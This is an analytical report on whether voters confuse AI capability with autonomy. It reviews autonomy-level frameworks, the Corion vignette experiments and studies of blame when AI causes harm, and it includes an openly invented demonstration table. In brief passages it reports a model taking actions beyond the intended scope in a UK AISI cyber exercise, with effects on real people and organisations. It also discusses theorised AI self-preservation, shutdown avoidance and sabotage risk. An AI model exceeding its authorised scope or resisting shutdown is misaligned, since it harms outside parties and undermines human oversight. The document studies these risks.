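# Public confusion of AI capability with AI autonomy and its effect on policy demands

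## Capability, autonomy and what confusing them would mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do when given a task, and how well. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person's instruction or approval. Commercial products often gain both at once, but neither implies the other. One system can do expert work but act only on command, while another can run unattended for weeks doing a simple task.

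The difference between capability and autonomy matters for policy because it changes what could go wrong. If a very capable system acts only on command, the obvious danger is misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. A system that acts by itself adds the danger of misalignment, where it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Requiring an off-switch does little to stop a fraudster who wants the system running, while a law against fraud does little to prevent harmful actions that no person chose. Voters who confuse capability with autonomy may therefore demand rules that don't address the danger they are worried about.

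Conflation means treating evidence of capability as evidence of autonomy, or the reverse. Whether voters and legislators do this is an empirical question, though it is easy to assume the answer. Many AI systems in 2026 plan and act with little supervision, so a person who fears autonomous AI may be well informed, not confused.

### Four machines

| System | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very narrow: fast, reliable arithmetic | None: nothing happens until someone presses a key |
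| Robot vacuum cleaner | Low: it cleans floors tolerably | Considerable: it starts on a timer, finds its way and returns to its charger in an empty house |
| Protein-structure predictor | Very high, in one scientific field | Almost none: a researcher submits a sequence and gets back a shape |
| Coding agent | High across most software work | High: it plans, edits and tests for hours with few approvals |

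Software such as AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and computes the shape into which the chain folds. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, lists protein structure prediction among the fields where AI passed top human professionals almost as soon as it reached their level. Yet this software is a tool, meaning a system that acts only when a person uses it, for that person's purpose. A coding agent, by contrast, is an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision.

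Even the calculator's row could change while its arithmetic stayed the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. This agent is highly autonomous although it can do very little. The paper also describes an agent with excellent benchmark scores that has low autonomy because it must consult its user before every action. In both cases, the arrangements for using the agent determine how autonomous it is.

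### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment to the engineering body SAE's levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

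- Operator: the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand.
- Collaborator: user and agent split the plan between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no way to take the controls.
- Approver: the agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a signature on something consequential.
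- Observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The exercise keeps the model, its software tools and the computer the same to show that developers still choose the level of autonomy when capabilities are fixed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also presents a scheme from Morris and colleagues (2023) that ties autonomy more closely to capability, with higher levels of autonomy becoming possible as capability advances. The two views are partly compatible, since anyone can leave a weak system to work unsupervised, but it will fail at hard tasks.

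Feng and colleagues' own method for measuring autonomy still partly measures capability. An assessor runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds more user involvement each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent that only gets better at the tasks can therefore move up the scale, even if nobody has redesigned how it interacts with its user.

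A more important gap for anyone studying public fear is that the scale measures supervision, whereas films and headlines about runaway machines are usually about the machines' aims. Even at the observer level, an agent still writes the report that the user asked for. It helps to separate three degrees of autonomy.

In the mildest form of autonomy, a system takes steps without approval. A person sets the goal and the method, and the system carries out the steps unwatched, as a script does when it renames ten thousand files.

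Next, a system can choose the means to a goal that a person has set. In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, the goal of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model itself chose actions beyond the intended scope of the exercise, and that these affected real people and organisations.

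The strongest degree of autonomy is pursuing goals that nobody set. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this could happen. In goal misspecification, people state a goal loosely and the system pursues an interpretation they never intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but the wrong behaviour afterwards. They worry most about self-preservation, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Self-preservation is also hard to classify, since a system may begin avoiding shutdown as a means to a goal that a person did set, and the distinction would matter little to someone trying to switch it off.

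The authority people give a system is separate from all of these. Suppose a bank lets a scoring formula refuse loans and has no clerk review the refusals. The formula has no initiative, but its output is final because the bank made it so. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which depends on the workflow's design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the nature of the action. The bank can easily bring back the clerk's review, but it may not be able to reverse the effects of a year of refusals. Someone who objects to this arrangement is objecting to the bank's decision and may have no view about self-directed machines.

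### Why a powerful system might look self-directed

A person might read that an AI system now outperforms specialists at a difficult job and conclude that AI is slipping out of human control. There are at least three possible explanations for this inference.

In the conflation explanation, which gives this subject its name, the reader takes an AI's performance itself as a sign of self-direction. This inference works well enough for people, since highly skilled adults generally do have plans. Anthropomorphism, which is describing or treating a system as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions, would extend the inference to machines, where it lacks that justification. Agentive wording, which presents the AI as the doer, as in "the AI recommended a cure", may encourage this.

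But the reader may be making a reasonable inference from background knowledge. Companies sell their capable models as agents, and Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points to the strong incentive they have to market products as agentic. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries favours systems with more autonomy. Anyone who hears of a powerful new model and expects it to act by itself before long is forecasting from how the industry behaves. Bensinger and colleagues go further, arguing that artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior". If they are right, sufficient capability would itself be evidence of autonomy.

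The inference also has some support from professional risk assessors. Anthropic claimed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The report discusses misalignment under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1", and its argument starts with a claim about capability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published an assessment of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims.

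The review was fairly light. Its three authors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had also cited Opus 4's "limited capabilities" in 2025 as one reason for judging the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the earlier models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low. Such limits change, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again found catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

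If limited ability is the main reassurance, then greater ability is cause for concern, and a member of the public who sees it that way is reasoning much as METR did. But this argument concerns how much damage a misaligned system could do and how well it could hide its conduct. It gives no reason to think that a particular system acts unprompted. The risks that Bengio and colleagues expect to grow with capability are those of agentic systems. Doubling a protein predictor's accuracy, for example, is no reason to expect it to act on its own initiative.

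An ambiguous question can also make people look confused when they are not. Suppose a pollster asks, "Are you worried about losing control of powerful AI?" One respondent pictures a system that resists shutdown, another pictures criminals with a powerful tool, and a third pictures a handful of companies that nobody elected. All three answer yes. If an analyst then files their answers under "fear of autonomous AI," the analyst has introduced the confusion. Questions about whether AI should "make decisions" have the same problem because, as Brookings observes of legal drafting, the phrase blurs the difference between a system producing an output and a person deciding to act on it.

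Experts also have no agreed answer against which to judge the public's level of worry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Testing whether people distinguish capability from autonomy is therefore safer than testing whether they worry the right amount.

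### Is AI a tool with someone behind it?

Specialists disagree about whether the word "autonomy" describes anything in an AI system. The linguist Emily Bender is among the best-known sceptics. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) regard AI systems as things that people build and use. They object to language that puts "the automated system in the driver's seat" because it hides what those people do and are responsible for. They would drop even the word "capabilities". They prefer to say what a model is good for, who is using it and to do what, because saying that a model is good at something suggests skill. They trace the complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and should call it "G0034" and see whether anyone is still convinced that it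 understands.

On this view, the fear of self-directed machines owes a good deal to sales language, which benefits companies by making their products look cleverer than they are and by shifting the blame for failures onto the products.

Bengio and colleagues think that agency is real, comes in degrees, and is what makes advanced AI dangerous. They say it depends on how goal-directed a system is, how intelligent it is, and what range of actions is open to it (its affordances). They propose building highly intelligent systems that have no goals of their own. Their design, Scientist AI, combines a model of the world that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. Researchers could question it directly. It could also serve as a safeguard on an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, so that the action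 goes ahead only if that probability is low enough.

Both camps would call it a mistake to infer self-direction from performance alone, but they would want quite different things from legislators. Bender and Inie's argument leads towards holding makers and users to account. Bengio and colleagues want society to avoid highly agentic systems until someone knows how to control them.

Bender and Inie's point about accountability seems right whatever agents turn out to do, since a company that deploys an agent remains answerable for it. Their vocabulary seems less adequate for the British cybersecurity exercise. "Testers used a model to retrieve a file" is true, but it omits the nine runs in which the model went where no tester had sent it. Bengio and colleagues can describe those runs, but their Scientist AI was a research plan when they published it. They also concede that somebody could turn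 such a system into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach a goal, doing it, and feeding back the result. Since a short software loop may be enough to turn a very capable tool into a very capable agent, someone who fears the tool because of what a stranger could make of it is not confusing capability with autonomy.

### Three kinds of rule

Policy demands can be sorted in roughly the same way. A capability rule applies to a system because of how powerful it is, for example by requiring testing before release for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An autonomy rule governs how far a system may act alone, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent transfers money. A use rule governs what people may do with a system, and a familiar example is a ban on sexual deepfakes.

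Feng and colleagues propose a more elaborate autonomy rule, under which an outside body would issue each agent an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest of the five levels at which it may operate, given its model, software tools and setting. The developer would have to prove that the agent does not exceed that level, and would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these.

The statutes and bills examined later do not always fit a single category, and neither do company policies. Feng and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind set some thresholds by whether a model can complete certain tasks autonomously, including AI research. These thresholds are triggered by an ability to work alone. A person can also sensibly want all three kinds of rule at once, so support for an autonomy rule is not by itself evidence of confusion. Support that changes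 for the wrong reason would be.

### A test for conflation

Researchers can test whether people confuse capability with autonomy by using a vignette experiment, in which participants read randomly assigned versions of a short description and then answer the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in age, politics and prior feelings about AI. A difference between their answers that is too large to be explained by chance can therefore be attributed to the wording.

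The test for conflation holds the described autonomy fixed and raises the described capability. Every participant reads that a system answers only when a user submits a question, and stops after each answer. In the weak version its answers are about as good as a student's. In the capable version they beat those of leading specialists. Participants then rate, from 1 to 7, how far the system acts on its own, and how strongly they support one rule of each kind. The quantity of interest is a difference of averages:

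change in perceived autonomy = average rating (capable version) − average rating (weak version)

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 (invented) | Weak version | Capable version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 2.4 | 3.3 | +0.9 |
| Support for an autonomy rule | 4.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |
| Support for a capability rule | 4.1 | 4.5 | +0.4 |
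| Support for a use rule | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 |

Perceived autonomy rose by 0.9 even though both groups read the same words about autonomy. Support for every rule also rose, perhaps because a stronger system makes people want more regulation in general, so the raw rise of 0.7 overstates the shift towards autonomy rules in particular. Subtracting the average rise for the other two rules gives 0.7 − (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45.

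Whether a 0.9-point difference is large depends on how much answers vary within each group. Cohen's d divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points, d is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random reader of the capable version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the weak version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

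The result must show a rise in both perceived autonomy and support for autonomy rules. If only perceived autonomy rises, people have misread the system, but this hasn't changed what they want from government. If only support for the rules rises, conflation is a poor explanation, because participants may simply reason that a more powerful system should be watched more closely. That reasoning is worth taking seriously because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

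Even the full pattern could come from reasonable inference, since participants may not believe the description or may answer about the product they expect next year. A careful study would therefore ask participants what the description said, how far the system acts alone now, and how far they expect its makers to let it act alone later. If only the last rating rises, participants are making a forecast. A rise in perceived current autonomy among people who correctly recall that the system only answers questions is much harder to explain as anything but conflation.

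An experiment that varies the described autonomy instead tests whether people respond to autonomy, not whether they confuse it with capability. People in the Corion experiments did respond to such descriptions, but a reader who worries about self-direction after being told that an assistant is self-directed has understood the text.

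## The Corion experiments: an assistant described as self-directed

Corion is a fictional product, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, told some people that Corion can switch itself on and choose its own goals, and told others that it does nothing until somebody turns it on. The list of tasks was the same for everyone, so the experiments can show whether people take in the information they are given about autonomy and whether it changes what they want banned, but not whether they confuse capability with autonomy.

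The paper reports three pilot studies with 374 people and four experiments with 2,702, all American adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The researchers preregistered every study, recording their plans before collecting the data. Pauketat, Manoli and Anthis (2026) announced the paper's peer-reviewed publication at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in April 2026. The first two experiments appear to date from 2022 or earlier, because the researchers contrast Experiment 2 with Experiment 3, which they ran after the arrival of ChatGPT.

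### What laypeople mean by autonomy

The researchers ran pilots first because they wanted descriptions that matched what ordinary people mean by autonomy and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). In one pilot, 124 participants defined both words themselves. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked capacities by how closely they were connected with each word. They linked autonomy to a fairly narrow set of capacities, namely choosing for oneself, controlling oneself, being able to adopt new goals, not depending on other people, and having free will. Their idea of sentience was broader. It was mainly about pain, pleasure and moods, but it also included self-awareness, being alive, human-like intelligence and, again, free will. A further 150 people tested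 draft descriptions of an AI, and their answers supported the wording the researchers later used.

An agent that writes an assigned report unsupervised is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but it might not count as autonomous by the pilot participants' everyday standard, because it never changes its goal. Survey respondents asked about "autonomous AI" may therefore imagine something closer to a machine with a will than to the coding agents that companies sell.

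People associated intelligence with sentience, not with autonomy, so they do not seem to consider intelligence part of what autonomy means. This is only mild evidence against conflation, because conflation concerns what people infer, and they could still infer autonomy from intelligence. Similarly, many people would guess that a very tall stranger plays basketball, even though height is not part of the definition of a basketball player.

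### One assistant, two descriptions

Experiment 1 had 254 participants, after the researchers dropped 20 who failed an attention check. They randomly assigned 125 participants to read about a passive Corion and 129 to read about a self-directed one. Each group read seven statements and a short example. The passive Corion "cannot turn themselves on ever". In its example, a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, and the Corion stays off until somebody needs a calculation. The self-directed Corion "can turn themselves on at any time". In its example, it turns on when the breeze comes in and spends a long time reading about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations.

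Both groups then read the same story about a workday in which Corion takes the blame for a mistake and has to work overtime after its colleagues have stopped. Afterwards they rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100, and gave their views on AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7.

The passive Corion scored an average of 11.6 out of 100 for autonomy, and the self-directed one scored 74.7. Most other answers changed too, but by much less on questions that weren't about Corion.

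| What participants rated in Experiment 1 | Subject of the questions | Effect of the self-directed description (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | Corion | 3.20 |
| Mind (feelings and thinking together) | Corion | 1.47 |
| Perceived sentience | Corion | 1.30 |
| Respectful treatment | AI in general | 0.44 |
| Fairness | AI in general | 0.33 |
| Perceived harm | AI in general | 0.28 |
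| Support for bans | AI in general | 0.12 |

A d of 3.20 is very large. If answers followed a bell curve, a random reader of the self-directed version would rate Corion's autonomy higher than a random reader of the other version about 99% of the time. But this rating is close to a comprehension check, because the questions (about Corion's capacity "to decide their own goals", for example) repeat what participants had just read. The low score is more interesting as evidence about conflation, because people who read that Corion calculates, solves problems and does research still gave it 12 out of 100 for autonomy once they knew that somebody has to switch it on.

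The rise in perceived harm was modest (d = 0.28). If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the self-directed version would give the more worried answer about 58% of the time. The questions concern whether AI may be harmful, for instance to future generations, without specifying how. Participants might have had in mind a machine uprising, lost jobs, or an assistant that neglects its assigned work. The description also combines starting without permission, choosing tasks and setting goals, so it is unclear which of these worried participants.

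Reading about the self-directed Corion made participants more worried, but it also made them agree more strongly that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. The effects on respect and fair treatment were both larger than the effect on harm. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) cites a similar result from Lima and colleagues (2020), who found that describing AIs as fully autonomous raised support for letting them hold assets. Describing an AI as self-directed can evidently increase support for giving it rights as well as fear of it.

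The difference on bans, in the last row of the table, was not reliable (p = .335). If the description had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three.

### Autonomy and sentience run together

Experiment 2 used the same format but varied Corion's sentience instead of its self-direction. Its 256 participants read either that Corion has no senses, moods or emotions, or that it has "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods, and that it "felt intense pleasure" when the breeze came in. They rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy than the unfeeling one (d = 1.64), although the descriptions were about sensing and feeling rather than acting alone. Participants in Experiment 1 had made the reverse inference, rating the self-directed Corion about 30 points higher for sentience although its description was about goals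 and independence.

Readers have to guess about anything a description leaves out, and guessing is different from misreading. In Experiments 3 and 4, every participant therefore learned both whether Corion was self-directed and whether it could feel. Crossing the two properties gave four groups: neither property, autonomy only, sentience only, and both. Experiment 3 had 741 participants, who saw the two sets of facts side by side under explicit labels. Experiment 4 dropped the labels, in case they clashed with what participants already believed, and roughly doubled the sample to 1,451.

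(The paper gives 114 as the number of people in Experiment 4's "neither" group who failed the attention check. This must be a slip for 14. Only 14, together with the failures in the other groups and 13 responses lost to a technical error, accounts for the gap between the 1,530 people whom the researchers recruited and the 1,451 whose answers they analysed. A true figure of 114 would mean that nearly a quarter of the group had dropped out, enough to cast doubt on any comparison with it.)

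Participants inferred one property from the other much less when they were told about both. Converted to Cohen's d, the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy was about 0.44 in Experiment 3 and 0.42 in Experiment 4, down from 1.64. The effect of autonomy on perceived sentience was about 0.25 and 0.24, down from 1.30. The comparison is rough because the spread of answers differs between experiments, but most of the original effect seems to have come from participants filling in what they hadn't been told.

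The remaining effect looks like real conflation, but of autonomy with feeling rather than with capability. Participants who had read that Corion does not act independently still rated it as somewhat more autonomous when it was described as able to enjoy a breeze, though a careful reader would have no reason to do so. A public debate about whether chatbots have feelings could therefore make them seem more self-directed, even if their supervision has not changed.

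Sentience had no consistent effect on the policy questions. It raised support for bans in Experiment 2 (d = 0.30, p = .016), lowered it in Experiment 3 (d of about −0.15, p = .037) and had no detectable effect in Experiment 4, which had the largest sample (p = .869). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the news climate after ChatGPT, or the explicit labels, might explain the reversal in Experiment 3. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the paper analyses 42 effects, a few of which will cross the usual threshold of p = .05 by luck, and the two significant effects here point in opposite directions. Weighted by sample size, the average effect of sentience on support for bans is close to zero.

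The researchers also suggest that a sentient Corion may have seemed threatening in Experiment 2 because people assumed it was autonomous too. That could explain the rise in perceived harm, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in support for bans. In Experiment 1, directly describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived autonomy far more and had no reliable effect on support for bans.

### What the null results exclude

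A null result, where a study finds no reliable difference, can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to see one. To tell these apart it helps to ask how large an effect could be and still fit the data. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the margin of error on Cohen's d is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

and the observed d plus or minus this margin is the 95% confidence interval. A method that treats values outside the interval as excluded will be wrong about one time in twenty.

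With groups of 125 and 129 people in Experiment 1, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.125, or about 0.25. The effect on support for bans was 0.12, so the interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.37. That range includes both zero and 0.28, the size of the effect on perceived harm. The description may therefore have had no effect on support for bans, or it may have raised support as much as it raised perceived harm.

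For the later experiments, the paper reports an F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them. For two conditions, d is approximately √F × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). In Experiment 4, 726 people read about a self-directed Corion and 725 did not, so √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) is 0.0525 and the margin of error for d is 0.10. The same arithmetic gives the other figures below.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (d) | Size of its effect on support for bans (d) | Largest rise in support that fits the data (d) |
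|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | less than 0.01 | 0.11 |

Experiment 4 is much more informative than Experiment 1, because it excludes any rise much above d = 0.1. The standard deviation of answers to the ban questions was about 1.9 points in Experiment 1. If it was similar in Experiment 4, the largest rise that fits the data is about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. The average would rise by that much if one reader in thirty moved from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

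By Experiment 4, describing the assistant as self-directed increased fear only slightly, by 0.11. Perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.58 across participants in that experiment. If the extra fear carried over to support for bans at that rate, support would rise by 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06, which is too small a change to detect reliably even with 1,451 people. The null result is therefore compatible with fear influencing policy views in the ordinary way, and the data don't quite support the conclusion that autonomy frightens people without changing their policy demands.

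In an exploratory analysis, Pauketat and colleagues found signs that the descriptions raised perceived harm by raising perceived autonomy, but no such path to policy support. They call this evidence preliminary. Their summary table marks the hypothesis that autonomy increases perceived threat as supported in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but this is true only of the harm questions. Their overall average effect for autonomy (d = 0.70) doesn't show how autonomy affected support for policies, because it covers everything participants rated, from Corion's autonomy, where the effect was very large, to the bans, where there was hardly any.

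The effect on fear may have shrunk between Experiments 1 and 4 because people were getting used to AI. The share of participants who worked with AI rose from 12% to 24%. But the margin of error in Experiment 1 is wide enough that the true effect could have been small all along.

### Which bans?

All of this concerns three bans. One statement was "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans", and another called for a ban on developing sentience in AI. The third was probably a ban on robot-human hybrids, because Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) combined these three bans into a measure of caution in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

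Two of them appear to be about altered human beings and the other is about feelings, so none is a rule about autonomy. Participants who read about Corion dropping its calculations had no way to say that office assistants should need permission before changing tasks, or should have a reliable off-switch. The finding, strictly, is that reading about one self-directed assistant does little to make people want to ban cyborgs and sentient machines, which is not very surprising.

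The measure still has some merit. In every experiment, people who thought AI harmful were considerably more likely to support the bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, so the answers reflect a general wariness of AI. The results also held when the researchers left out the question about sentience. If learning about autonomy had made people want to stop AI development in general, some of that effect should have appeared in the answers, but in Experiment 4 it did not.

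High initial support seems unlikely to explain the lack of a rise. Although 63% of US adults favoured banning smarter-than-human AI in 2023, and 69% favoured banning sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), participants disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on a seven-point scale, and many could have moved up. It also seems unlikely that sympathy for Corion offset the fear, since Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution and moral consideration for sentient AIs in the 2021 AIMS survey.

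A better explanation is that participants learned about one assistant and then answered questions about what the whole world should do about AI in general. Pauketat and Anthis noted in 2022 that researchers usually assume that reactions to one robot carry over to AIs as a group. In the Corion experiments, reactions carried over only weakly, and a person may sensibly think that Corion is badly designed without wanting to change the law for every other system. Pauketat and colleagues add that other research has found that what one AI does affects opinions of AI in general, so a report of real conduct might influence people more than a list of an invented product's properties.

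People may also respond more strongly when the policy question is closer to what they have just read about. The paper reviews an earlier experiment by Złotowski and colleagues (2017) in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research. Participants in that experiment read about a robot and were then asked about a policy on robots. Their response counts against treating the Corion results as proof that perceived autonomy has no influence on policy demands.

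### Ability stayed the same, at least on paper

No participant in these experiments read that Corion was highly capable or barely competent. The 63-point gap in perceived autonomy shows that people can distinguish what a system does from who decides that it does it, when they read a page of emphatic statements making that distinction. Someone who reads that a new model has beaten specialists at a difficult job usually gets no such page and has to infer the model's autonomy from the rest of the article.

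Experiment 2 is closer to that situation, because its participants knew Corion's tasks but had to judge its autonomy without being told about it. Their judgments differed by 37 points depending on whether Corion could sense and feel. Some of that difference may have come from perceived capability, since "unlimited sensing capacities" sounds like a claim about ability as much as about experience, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It does show that when people are not told how autonomous a system is, they base much of their judgment on another of its properties.

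Participants may also have made the opposite conflation, taking autonomy as a sign of capability. They rated the self-directed Corion much higher for "mind", but the six-item scale averages emotional capacities with cognitive ones such as thinking analytically. Participants may have thought that the self-directed Corion was cleverer, or only that it had more feelings. Earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues cite found that people attribute more competence to an AI they perceive as autonomous.

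The researchers think that a system's ability could also suggest autonomy, and they warn designers that stressing its competence might therefore make it seem more threatening. This is almost exactly the conflation hypothesis, but they offer it as a conjecture and list intelligence among the capacities that future experiments should examine. Existing work on robots doesn't settle the question. Pauketat and Anthis cite one study in which robots seemed threatening when they outperformed humans at physical and mental tasks, and another in which they seemed threatening when they were more autonomous. People could fear a more capable robot because they assume it will act by itself, or because they expect it to take their jobs.

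With small changes, Experiment 4 could serve as the conflation test described earlier. Researchers would vary ability instead of sentience and give only half of the participants the facts about autonomy. Comparing two halves of a sample of 1,451 would give them about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.15.

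## Two experiments on who is blamed when AI causes harm

The Corion stories had no injured victims. When an AI system hurts somebody, people's views about who is responsible affect what they want from the law. Someone who blames the user has a reason to want tougher penalties for misuse. Someone who blames the developer, which built the system, or the deployer, which offers it to the public, may prefer safety testing or a right to sue the company. Someone who blames the AI itself may want it restrained, perhaps with an off-switch, but the victim cannot recover losses from an AI system, because it has no money and cannot be sued.

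Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that a defendant is liable only if the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. They argue that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, so ordinary intuitions about AI could influence verdicts.

Wording can change such intuitions. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky (2011) about a tablecloth that catches fire. Some participants read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" while reaching for a napkin, and others read that "the candle toppled" as she reached. The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Tonković and colleagues replicated the result in 2022.

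Still, people who place more blame on an AI do not necessarily demand less of its maker, because they can blame one party and expect another to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lima and colleagues (2023) in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Dr. A.I. in two wordings

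Petersen and Almor note that AI companies often use agentive wording for their products. They gave each of 122 students at the University of South Carolina one of two versions of a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that gives dangerous medical advice.

| Part of the story | AI as agent (57 students) | AI as instrument (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose | "Dr. A.I. tried to provide accurate, tailored medical advice" | "Dr. A.I. was designed to provide accurate, tailored medical advice" |
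| The basis for its advice | "what it knew about users' symptoms" | "the company's data about users' symptoms" |
| The harmful event | "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure" | "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure … was generated by Dr A.I." |

Both versions end with several people in hospital, one dead, and the families preparing to sue the company, Health A.I. The versions differ slightly in content as well as grammar. For example, only the instrumental version mentions the company's data, which is a fact about the company's involvement.

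The students then rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and how much experience they had with AI. Petersen and Almor expected agentive wording to have more influence on people with little experience, who don't understand how such a system works and might default to treating it as a person.

As predicted, students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible when they read the agentive version, while more experienced students did not (interaction p = .032). But across all students, the AI's average rating was almost the same in both versions. Experience made a larger difference. The least experienced quarter of the sample gave the AI an average rating of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

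If the interaction is real, agentive wording would make people want to restrain the AI itself mainly if they are new to AI. That group is probably shrinking. In a study that the journal received in September 2024, the median student rated their experience at 10 out of 100. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which almost half of American adults had used AI chatbots by June 2026.

### Did the wording protect the company?

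Petersen and Almor also report that agentive wording shifted responsibility away from Health A.I. among all readers, and more strongly among experienced ones. The evidence for this shift is weak, and the average ratings run slightly in the opposite direction. If the effect were real, companies could reduce demands for developer liability just by making their products the subjects of sentences.

| Average responsibility | Agentive wording | Instrumental wording |
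|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The difference of 2.8 points for the company has a margin of error of about 8, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 11. Petersen and Almor warn that averages are a poor summary of these ratings, because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. They rely instead on a regression model for ordered answers, which is reasonable, but the model's results do not fit their claim either.

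Each effect has a z value whose sign shows its direction. For the AI's responsibility, z is −1.86 for wording and 2.13 for the interaction between wording and experience. Petersen and Almor interpret this to mean that inexperienced students held the AI more responsible under agentive wording, and that the effect faded as experience grew. For the company's responsibility, the values have the same signs, at −2.01 and 2.42. If they coded both models the same way, inexperienced students also held the company more responsible under agentive wording, and only experienced students held it less responsible. Reversing the code for the second model would not support the claim either, because the effect would then weaken with experience instead of strengthening.

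The paper also has a smaller discrepancy. It gives a p-value of .036 for a z of −2.01, which corresponds to about .044. A misprint might explain these discrepancies, and the data are public, so anyone could check.

The sample raises further doubts. Petersen and Almor excluded 35 of their 157 recruits (22%) for not finishing or for forgetting the main points of the story, including, in some cases, that an AI was involved. These students had already read their version of the story, so if one wording made the AI easier to remember, the exclusions could have left two groups that were no longer comparable.

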